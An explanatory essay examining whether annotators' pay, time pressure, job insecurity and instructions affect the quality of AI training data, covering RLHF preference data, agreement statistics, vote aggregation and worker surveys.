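# Whether Annotator Working Conditions Affect the Quality of AI Training Data

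## How people produce AI training data and how its quality is measured

Data annotation means adding human judgments to raw material so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. A person might mark a comment as harmful or harmless, draw a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write an ideal answer for a chatbot to imitate. People paid to do this are called annotators, or raters when they judge a model's output. AI developers use the results to train and test models. Annotators' working conditions vary widely, including their pay and how the buyer calculates it, the time they get, their job security, the clarity of their instructions, and the amount of distressing material they have to look at. People have long disagreed about whether these differences affect the data.

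*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects error estimates for some widely used datasets. About 6% of the test items are wrong in CoNLL-2003, a standard collection for teaching models to find names in text. The figure is 24% for TACRED, which covers relations between people, places and organisations, and may be as high as 30% for GoEmotions, which labels text by emotion. These estimates don't identify what caused the errors, so they don't show how many would have been prevented by better working conditions.

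### From instructions to a label

A developer who wants a model to flag harmful comments on a forum first draws up a list of permitted labels (harmful, harmless) and guidelines for choosing between them. The guidelines should settle whether joking threats, such as "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my lunch again," count as harmful. Klie and colleagues recommend a pilot next, in which a small team labels a sample full of awkward cases to find out where the guidelines fail. The project manager then trains the annotators, often after a qualification test, and sends out the data in batches.

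Three annotators label the lunch comment separately. Two choose "harmless" and one chooses "harmful". Their batch also includes some gold questions, whose answers the manager already knows. When the batch comes back, the manager looks at the scores on the gold questions, how often the annotators agreed, and a hand-checked sample. If the results are poor, the manager can retrain people, rewrite the guidelines, return the batch for correction or drop an annotator. If the results are good enough, the manager settles on one label per item, usually by majority vote and sometimes by asking an expert.

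So the comment enters the dataset as "harmless". During training, the model predicts a label for the comment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next prediction is closer to the label in the dataset. This step includes no record of the guidelines or the annotator who disagreed, unless the developer has deliberately kept the individual votes.

That is the recommended procedure. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. They rated most of the quality management as good or excellent but 30% as subpar, and they found few mentions of pilots or annotator training.

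### From a prompt to a reward

Training chatbots requires another kind of label, because most requests have no single right answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the outputs people prefer. Developers publish little about how they collect this feedback. The fullest public account is still *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

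One of that paper's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. An annotator writes a good answer to such a prompt, and the developer trains an existing language model on many of these demonstrations (InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts). Until then the model could only continue a text plausibly, but now it starts to respond to requests. It then generates four to nine answers to the career prompt, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. These comparisons are called preference data.

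The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers have a definite meaning. For two answers A and B,

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If one answer scores a point higher, it predicts that about 73% will prefer that answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No person rates anything in this stage, so the raters' judgments reach the finished chatbot through the reward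 model, which imitates them and can reproduce their mistakes.

Preference data is also harder to check than a harmful/harmless label. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be judged better than the alternatives, so all the answers might be wrong, or all might be fine. OpenAI's raters, who had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

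### Who employs annotators and how they earn

*Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) lists the people who annotate data: crowdworkers, domain experts, company employees, student assistants, and researchers labelling their own data. Crowdworkers choose tasks on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where requesters split jobs into very small tasks and set prices in advance.

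Work on such platforms often pays a piece rate, a fixed amount per completed item however long it takes. Researchers also pay this way outside these platforms. For *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, three postgraduates received $0.05 per item. The researchers expected each item to take about 20 seconds, which comes to $9 an hour, but an annotator who took 40 seconds would have earned $4.50 an hour. The Mechanical Turk survey in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) offered $1.45 for 20 questions. The researchers estimated that it would take ten minutes, or $8.70 an hour, but a worker who took fifteen would have earned $5.80 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

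Workers paid by the hour don't earn more by working faster. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) hired 21 raters through Prolific at $15 an hour, after they scored above 80% on a ten-item test. Some buyers also pay a bonus based on how many of a worker's answers they judge correct, typically on gold questions.

Large developers mostly buy data from vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for preference data, worth around $500,000 over six weeks. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Annotators may know very little about these arrangements. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026) follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with the vendor Mercor and never learned whose model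 she was training, because managers referred only to "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

Other annotators are employed by the developer. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents, used two annotators from a pool of full-time employees and interns who did this work during normal working hours, so they were not paid a separate rate for it.

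### What developers buy in 2026

Developers now use models for part of the routine work. In *RubiCap* (2026), a project on detailed image captioning, generating captions and grading criteria with commercial models cost about $0.013 an image, compared with $5 to $10 for commercial human annotation of the same collection. According to Lambert, developers still want people to provide training prompts, preference data, and help with tasks at the limit of what models can do, though the balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is not public.

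Much of the demand is for professional judgment. A computer can test whether code runs, and a model can practise against that test. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging them. Katya and several hundred others did this work. They invented requests that a user might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

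Such a list is called a rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Surge AI produces them. One expert writes the prompt, a reference answer and 10 to 40 separate criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disputes. During training, a language model judges each answer against each criterion, so an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns a larger reward than one that meets 15. The experts have to check that the judge interprets their criteria as intended. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked down the phrase "his heart" until the expert reworded the criterion. In an experiment by Surge AI (which sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result), training a small model on 1,000 such prompts raised the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts by 15.5 percentage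 points. One expert's work has a great deal of influence on training, because a badly written criterion misgrades every answer the model tries on that prompt.

This work pays far more than five cents an item. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, researchers hired experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour. The job board AITraining.jobs listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Advertised rates don't measure what workers actually earn, and they differ widely between vendors. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows one platform offering US residents $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while another offers $24. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

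### Accuracy, agreement and validity

The simplest measure of quality is accuracy, the share of answers that match a known correct one. Gold questions measure it for each annotator, and hand-checking a sample measures it for a finished dataset. Both methods require an answer key, which the career prompt doesn't have. Where a key exists, it is only as reliable as the experts who wrote it.

Agreement needs no key. It measures how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage can flatter them, because two people who label most things "harmful" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, removes that luck:

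κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two raters label 100 comments, agree on 80, and each mark 70 as harmful. Their answers must then fall out like this:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 60 | 10 |
| **Rater A: harmless** | 10 | 20 |

If each rater had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "harmful" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of comments and "harmless" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, meaning the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The two annotators for *RideWay* agreed slightly less often, on 78.3% of 23 comparisons, but their kappa was higher, at 0.658, because their answers were spread more evenly, which lowered chance agreement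 to about 0.37.

The formula for kappa does not take the correct answer into account. If the guidelines told both raters to mark any mention of killing as harmful, and 15 of the 60 comments in the top left cell were jokes like the one about the lunch, both raters would be wrong about all 15, and kappa would still be 0.52. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

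The remaining measure is validity, which is whether the label captures what the developer needs. There is no formula for it, and what counts as valid depends on why the developer asked a person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes the possible reasons. If raters stand in for the designers, a valid label is the one the designers would have given, and gold questions and agreement are both fair tests. If raters supply evidence about a fact, a valid label is one that matches the fact. But if the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, or wants the public to have a say in how the model behaves, disagreement between raters may be accurate information, and a manager who removes the dissenting raters makes the data worse while raising the agreement score.

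### Random and systematic error

Annotators' mistakes do more damage when annotators tend to err in the same direction. Suppose three annotators each mislabel one comment in ten, independently of one another. A majority vote is then wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same comment, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. With five annotators, it happens less than 1% of the time. Independent mistakes like these are called random error, and combining answers removes most of it.

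Now suppose the guidelines omit veiled threats, one comment in ten contains one, and all three annotators let every one of them through. Each annotator is still wrong about one comment in ten, but now the vote is too, and hiring more annotators with the same guidelines will not help. This is systematic error, and an agreement score will not reveal it because the annotators agree on every one of these comments.

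A bored annotator clicking at random would add mostly random error. Raters in a hurry who all favour the longer answer would add systematic error. Lambert counts the effect of professional raters' workplaces on the preferences they record among the field's open questions. The broader question is whether low or piece-rate pay, time pressure, insecure work, unclear instructions and distress make training data worse, whether the damage reaches the trained models, and whether ethical sourcing (buying data work on decent terms) therefore pays for itself. One view is that poor conditions produce poor data, so developers who treat annotators badly damage their own models. Another is that task design and answer checking matter far more than working conditions. A third is that developers owe annotators decent conditions whether or not those conditions affect the data.

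## The view that poor working conditions produce poor data

An annotator who earns a few cents per comment loses money whenever she stops to think about one. Scholars and labour groups who blame working conditions for bad data begin with incentives like this. They argue that annotators who rush, ask no questions and guess at the rules are responding sensibly to the job rather than being lazy, and that their replacements would soon do the same.

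### From the terms of the job to the label

*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at Google Research, sets out much of this argument. It surveys earlier studies of crowdwork to examine how annotators' backgrounds and working conditions affect the labels they produce. One of those studies found that crowdworkers do 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, including time spent searching for tasks, which reduces a nominal $10 an hour to about $7.70. It also found that 94% of crowdworkers had done work that a buyer rejected or didn't pay for. On Chinese platforms, workers often receive nothing until a task has passed inspection, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

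If a worker can't tell which of her hours will earn money, finishing as many items as possible looks like the safest plan. (The threat of rejection could also make her more careful, which is a good reason to test the effect of pay rather than assume it.)

Suppose she then reaches the joke about the brother who ate the lunch, and doesn't know whether it counts as a threat. She isn't paid for the time it takes to ask, and she may not want to look slow to a client who can drop her tomorrow. Denton and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 study by Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang, write that workers tend instead to guess which answer the client wants, often with little idea of what the data is for. They assume that the client knows best, because the client supplied the data and the labels.

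Good training would have told the annotator how to label the joke. With thin guidelines and no training, she will misread some of the rules, and the buyer may reject her work without telling her why. She then loses her pay for that work without learning the correct rule. Denton and colleagues say that rejections often result from unclear instructions and a lack of useful feedback.

Low pay may also change who does the work. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people labelling misogynistic tweets, points out that the wages on offer help determine annotators' demographics. Different groups of people may give different answers about whether a tweet is misogynistic, even if all of them are careful.

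Annotators on a project usually work under the same piece rate, deadline and guidelines, so they will tend to take the same shortcuts. The resulting errors would be systematic, which is a more serious problem than a few careless individuals.

*The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* (2022), a paper about improving models by improving their data, argues that unfair treatment and tight algorithmic control make annotation work precarious, and that this affects the reliability of the whole data supply chain. In a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, which cited an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, a group of legislators also warned that such conditions harm workers and put the accuracy of AI systems at risk.

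### The scholars' evidence

*Whose Ground Truth?* contains no new data. Its evidence that poor communication harms the work is a survey it cites, in which many crowdworkers said so. Their answers do not show how many labels were wrong as a result.

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the US, and East and West Africa who were building AI for high-stakes purposes such as cancer detection and suicide prevention. Of these, 92% described at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data leads to a series of compounding problems later, and 45% described two or more in a single project. Developers usually noticed the trouble late, and it could force them to repeat expensive work or abandon a project. Sambasivan and colleagues blame a professional culture that rewards building models and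 treats work on data as menial. They think developers could have avoided most of the cascades.

This is good evidence that neglecting data causes harm. It is much weaker evidence about annotators' conditions, because the interviewees were developers and bad labels are only one way a cascade can start. In one example that higher pay for annotators would not have prevented, models for detecting eye disease learned from very clean images, then failed on real ones with small specks of dust.

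For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images and video for the car industry, along with ten managers and twelve engineers. Annotation firms of the kind they studied employ people full-time on fixed salaries, so these annotators should have escaped the worst effects of piece-rate pay. They still described unrealistic deadlines. Firms commonly raised the daily target as soon as people met it, and contracts lasted only 12 to 18 months on average. Even efforts to improve quality added to the strain, because they brought more layers of scrutiny.

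So a salary alone doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. But interviews can't show whether error rates rose along with the targets. Finding out requires changing the conditions and counting the errors, as *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) did in an experiment with pay and instructions.

### What workers report about their own output

Much of the testimony about data work concerns harm to workers, with little about the quality of the data. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published by Dawn, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi describes spending whole days with crime-scene photographs, zooming in on wounds to outline them, with no mental health support. Kanyugi also likens the pay at Remotasks, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, to "modern slavery". Kanyugi does not discuss whether the outlines were accurate, and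 neither does Scale AI in its response. The company told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task whenever they like, offers mental-health resources and pays at least the local minimum wage.

The same is true of *This is Capitalism*, a 2026 account of Apple's contractors in Spain from the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces. In it, an annotator named Luciana draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues to describe monotony, a sense of futility, and intense pressure to reach "impossible productivity targets". She also accuses her employer of illegally paying people different wages according to the language they work in, and says that Apple plays its contractors off against one another to get lower prices. But she describes what Apple buys as "high-quality AI training data". Her complaint is about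 exploitation, and even if all of it is true, the pressure may harm the workers without making the labels worse.

Her point about dependence on the client is easy to believe. Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores tras perder el contrato* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the vendor TransPerfect was laying off 266 of its 1,054 workers in Spain after losing an Apple contract for AI training. TransPerfect may not be Luciana's employer, but anyone doing this work for a single large client faces a similar risk.

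Some accounts of bad data don't show whether working conditions caused it. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that people training OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. An annotator might do that to make a living at a low rate, or to earn a good rate with less effort.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of US data workers, comes closer to linking working conditions to data quality. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, published it with the advocacy group TechEquity. The researchers surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them at length. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and earned a median of $15 an hour.

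Of the workers surveyed, 69% were given "average estimated times" for completing tasks, and more than half of this group felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear how they would be judged, and 36% found their training ineffective. According to the summary, 87% "regularly" got tasks for which they had not had adequate training, but this includes everyone who did not answer "never". For example, it includes the 37% who answered "sometimes", which could mean once a month. The share who said it happened several times a week or more was 46%.

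In one interview, a worker at the vendor Telus described having to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video might last three hours, but the system allowed and paid for only five minutes, however long the worker took. At the survey's median wage, someone who spent ten minutes on such a video would earn $7.50 an hour and would still have seen less than 6% of it. The worker said this made it harder to be accurate. A rater who skims is also likely to make mostly one kind of error, missing violations far more often than reporting ones that aren't there.

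A former worker for Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished wasn't paid. The worker, a business specialist, also recalled a reviewer with no business background marking down a correct response. Managers discouraged an appeal and advised submitting more good work to raise the average. If that happens often, annotators will learn from reviews to avoid giving correct responses.

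Workers criticized instructions most harshly. A fact-checker in Florida said that companies often write them hastily and then revise them three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. A rater in Ohio complained that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it.

A rater can reliably report whether she watched the whole video, why she skipped a task, and whether she was afraid to ask a question. Managers may not know these things, and a finished dataset won't contain them. She is much less reliable on how many of her ratings were wrong, particularly if nobody explains the rejections. The Florida estimate of 75% is one person's impression. She also can't say how many errors she would have made with ten minutes instead of five, or how many of her errors a reviewer later corrected.

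AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, where people with grievances are probably more likely to respond. Their percentages therefore describe the 160 respondents and can't be generalized to all US data workers. There may also be some bias in the other direction, because people who fear for their jobs have little reason to admit to careless work. The vendors have better evidence. One Telus worker said the company scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks, and comparing scores like those with the time allowed would do much to settle whether poor conditions produce poor data.

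### Google's raters

Some of the best-documented complaints come from people who rate answers for Google, because journalists have seen some of their instructions. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, six contract workers told Bloomberg that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as the company raced to catch up with OpenAI. They had to assess answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without expertise in them. Documents seen by Bloomberg, as quoted by OSnews, contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes.

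Many of these raters work through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor spoke to half a dozen people who had worked there, some of them on Gemini, Bard's successor. They felt that nobody treated them as respected professionals. The article also mentions that a new Google release had produced advice to glue cheese to pizza and eat a rock a day. A model can produce advice like that for many reasons besides a hurried rating, so it may not be connected to how the raters were treated.

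In 2025 a GlobalLogic subcontractor's employee told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, with five minutes per task and her times closely monitored. Another worker recalled that the man in charge of all the Google rating projects told staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the contract. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy after almost no training, using guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers they saw.

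Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which follows a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, describes a rule change that bears directly on accuracy. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they had no knowledge of the field. They could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if the prompt contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified.

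Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood. It also said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work.

This answers part of the complaint. Someone who knows no chemistry can still tell whether an explanation is well laid out, and a rating that Google uses only for measurement doesn't directly train the model. But a developer who measures a model badly may fail to notice what needs fixing, and combining ratings won't remove systematic errors, because most people who know no chemistry will fall for the same fluent, wrong answer. Google could give those ratings less weight if someone reads the notes that raters attach.

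## The view that task design and checking matter more than working conditions

A developer can correct a mistake without knowing whether the annotator who made it was tired, underpaid or careless. People who treat data quality as an engineering problem start from this fact. They expect some answers to be wrong whoever gives them, so they screen and test workers, buy several answers to each item and combine the results. They would usually rather pay another annotator to answer the same item than offer the first one better terms.

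People who hold this view agree with critics of working conditions that clear instructions matter. In *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling write that even workers with the best intentions will make errors if the instructions are ambiguous or the answer scale is badly designed. The two sides disagree about how much pay, time and security matter, and whether good checking can make up for poor working conditions.

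### Cheap labels that matched experts

The view owes much to an experiment by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, reported in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, such as rating the emotions in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected ten answers to each item, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82.

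One worker was usually worse than one expert, but the average of four workers' emotion ratings agreed with the other experts about as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger, but even ten were not quite enough for fear. In another task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The majority answer differed from the experts' answer key only once, in a passage where the key had wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

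Workers received only two cents for judging the similarity of 30 pairs of words, so someone who spent four seconds on each pair would have earned 60 cents an hour. Results like these make it hard to argue that low pay always ruins data. However, Snow and colleagues didn't vary the pay, so they couldn't tell whether two or three better-paid workers would have done as well as four. They also picked short tasks that they expected untrained people to manage, with numeric or multiple-choice answers, and these are very different from writing a model answer to a legal question.

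### Why voting works, and what it costs

Suppose five annotators label a comment, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each annotator is right 75% of the time, this comes to 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237, or about 90%. If each is right 85% of the time, it comes to about 97%. The same reasoning gives the results for other numbers of annotators:

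| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 94% | 97% | over 99% |

Voting only helps if annotators are right more often than not. On a question that misleads most people, extra votes make the result worse.

The table also shows that individual accuracy matters, because it determines how many votes the developer has to buy. Eleven annotators at 75% accuracy do about as well as five at 85%. If better conditions raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, a developer could pay each annotator roughly twice as much and get the same quality for the same money. The two sides disagree about whether better conditions would raise accuracy that much.

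Developers can also save money by buying more labels for some items than for others. *Get Another Label?*, by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, found that having imperfect annotators label every item several times can bring a considerable advantage when the raw data costs money to process, but that it is generally better to choose carefully which items to relabel. If the first two annotators disagree about a comment, for example, it is an obvious candidate for a third label.

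### Giving better annotators more weight

A simple majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. The manager can instead weight each annotator's vote according to her score on the gold questions. In the simplest version, an annotator with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Someone who is right 90% of the time counts as much as two people who are right 75% of the time, and someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version that also allowed for each worker's bias towards particular answers. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events.

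Gold questions, which have known answers, can be mixed into the work to check annotators or used beforehand in a qualification test that admits only people who score well enough. Both methods need plenty of questions. An annotator who gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 58% and 92%. With 80 right out of 100, the range is still 71% to 87%. A manager who drops people after a handful of gold questions will therefore lose some good annotators and keep some bad ones.

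Gold questions also take up experts' time. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the answers. They were working on patient records, in which different doctors may record different answers for the same patient. Applied to the harmful-comment task, their method works like this:

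1. Guess every label, for instance by taking the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each annotator mislabels harmful comments and how often she mislabels harmless ones. Estimate the share of comments that are harmful as well.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each comment is harmful, which gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
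4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

The third step can overturn a vote, as Passonneau and Carpenter show in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Put in terms of forum comments, their example has 20% harmful comments and three annotators:

| Annotator | Share of harmful comments she flags | Share of harmless comments she flags | Her answer here |
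|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | harmless |

If the comment is harmful, the chance of this combination of labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of comments that are harmful gives 0.00975. The same calculation for a harmless comment gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The second figure is nearly eight times the first, so the probability that the comment is harmless is 89%, although two of the three annotators called it harmful. This is partly because most comments are harmless. But even if half of them were harmful, C's label would still be more likely to be correct, because she rarely misses a harmful comment and the other two often label harmless comments harmful.

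The method also discounts answers from people who click without reading. Someone who marks 90% of comments as harmful regardless of their content has no effect on the result, because she is equally likely to give that answer whether or not a comment is harmful. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers per item, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. It labeled most items with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. However, the model estimates that certainty itself, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

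Researchers seldom report using these tools. Among the publications with human annotation that Klie and colleagues reviewed, 18% mentioned qualification tests and 9% mentioned gold questions. Where there were labels to combine, 34% reported majority voting and only 1% reported a probabilistic method such as Dawid and Skene's. Companies may do more than academics, but they publish less about it. Klie and colleagues also note that few studies have thoroughly measured how much each method improves quality, so the engineering view has some gaps in its evidence too.

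### Screening compared with pay

Kazai and colleagues compared screening and pay directly. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether pages from old books were relevant to a topic such as the sinking of the Titanic. Each task paid $0.10 or $0.25 and contained five or ten pages. Half of the batches were open to anyone, and the rest only to workers with over 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The researchers rejected the work of people who both rushed and skipped most of a typing check, then compared the remaining labels with those of trusted judges.

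Screening made more difference than pay to the average worker's accuracy, which was 55% in the open batches and 66% in the screened ones. Higher pay raised it only from 58% to 61%, which was not statistically significant. Under the worst terms, ten cents for ten pages with no screening, rejecting careless work raised the share of correct labels from 35% to 59%.

Yet pay mattered considerably among screened workers. With the higher rate, the share of correct labels rose from 63% to 71% in the five-page tasks and from 60% to 70% in the ten-page tasks. Without screening, the higher rate helped in the ten-page tasks, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55% in the five-page tasks because the money attracted people who marked nearly every page as relevant. This suggests that screening and higher pay work best together. However, workers chose their own tasks, so the higher rate may have attracted more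 accurate people, or persuaded them to do more of the work, without making anyone more careful.

Decent pay doesn't keep bad work off an open platform. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) paid $2.50 for a ten-minute survey, or $15 an hour, and admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%. They still discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

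### Errors that annotators share

The 90% figure for five annotators holds only if they make mistakes independently. If one comment in five contains a veiled threat that the guidelines don't cover and all five annotators miss, and each annotator is right 75% of the time overall, their majority vote is right only about 80% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. It assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. If only one annotator recognizes the veiled threats, the method will start from the majority's answers, count her correct labels as false alarms, and give her votes less weight on other comments too.

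Annotators can make the same errors even when the guidelines are good. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project on finding names in text, in which several annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. A shared time limit can have a similar effect, such as when every rater has five minutes to check a three-hour video.

Gold questions can expose an error that all the annotators share, because the answers come from someone outside the group. If an expert includes a veiled threat among the gold questions, the manager will see every annotator mislabel it. But a manager who had thought of veiled threats would probably have put them in the guidelines, so gold questions work best when experts label a random sample and find problems nobody expected.

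Annotators can also make the same mistakes because they use the same chatbot. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarizing task. If five annotators paste a comment into the same chatbot, the developer may get only one independent opinion after paying for five. Gold questions won't necessarily catch these annotators, since a capable model will answer many of the questions correctly.

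### How workers experience the checks

Gold questions measure an annotator's ordinary work only if she treats them like any other question. Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco (2023), in *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline*, interviewed 20 US crowdworkers about a browser plugin that estimates how likely a question is to be a test. Some saw no need for it because most test questions were already obvious. One liked the idea of a warning to pay more attention. An annotator who takes extra care only over the gold questions will score better on them than on everything else, and the developer will give her votes too much weight.

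Honest workers have a reason to want such a plugin, because missing one test question can cost them the pay for a whole job. Even so, only four of the 20 interviewees were largely positive about it. Nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative, some because they considered it cheating or worried about data quality. This is mildly reassuring for developers, although the interviewees were to be paid through Mechanical Turk afterwards, which gave them a reason to present themselves as conscientious.

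A rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, which many clients use to decide who can see their tasks. This hurts newcomers most, since someone with 100 completed tasks falls below 99% at her second rejection, while someone with 10,000 can have a hundred rejections without falling below it. The rate drops whether the mistake was the worker's or the client's. If the passage about the Egyptian president had been a gold question, the workers who answered it correctly would have failed. Bates and colleagues cite long-term fieldwork on Mechanical Turk which found that workers do bear the consequences of clients' errors.

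Timing checks have similar problems. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4% of workers said that a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% used the spare time for something else. One worker, warned about speeding, finished a survey, made lunch, read some text messages and then submitted it, a delay the client could not have distinguished from careful thought.

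It isn't clear how well approval rates identify good workers. They seemed to help in the experiment on book pages, but later evidence is mixed. Klie and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jonathan Kummerfeld as showing that approval filters have no clear relation to quality, while Huang and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that quality drops significantly when approval rates fall below 99%. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* concludes that approval ratings no longer work as a quality control. It also found that workers the company CloudResearch had vetted and approved gave better answers than those it had blocked, so screening can still work even if approval rates don't.

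### Checking with models and reviewers

Developers can now also use a model to check annotators' labels. Cleanlab's software tutorial, *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, describes one way to do this. The developer trains a model on the majority-vote labels and has it predict the label of each item without having trained on that item. The software uses these predictions to revise the labels and score the annotators. Because the model has learned from similar comments, it can add information that the votes on a single comment don't provide. For example, if hundreds of jokes about siblings are labeled "harmless", a single "harmful" label on another such joke may be a mistake.

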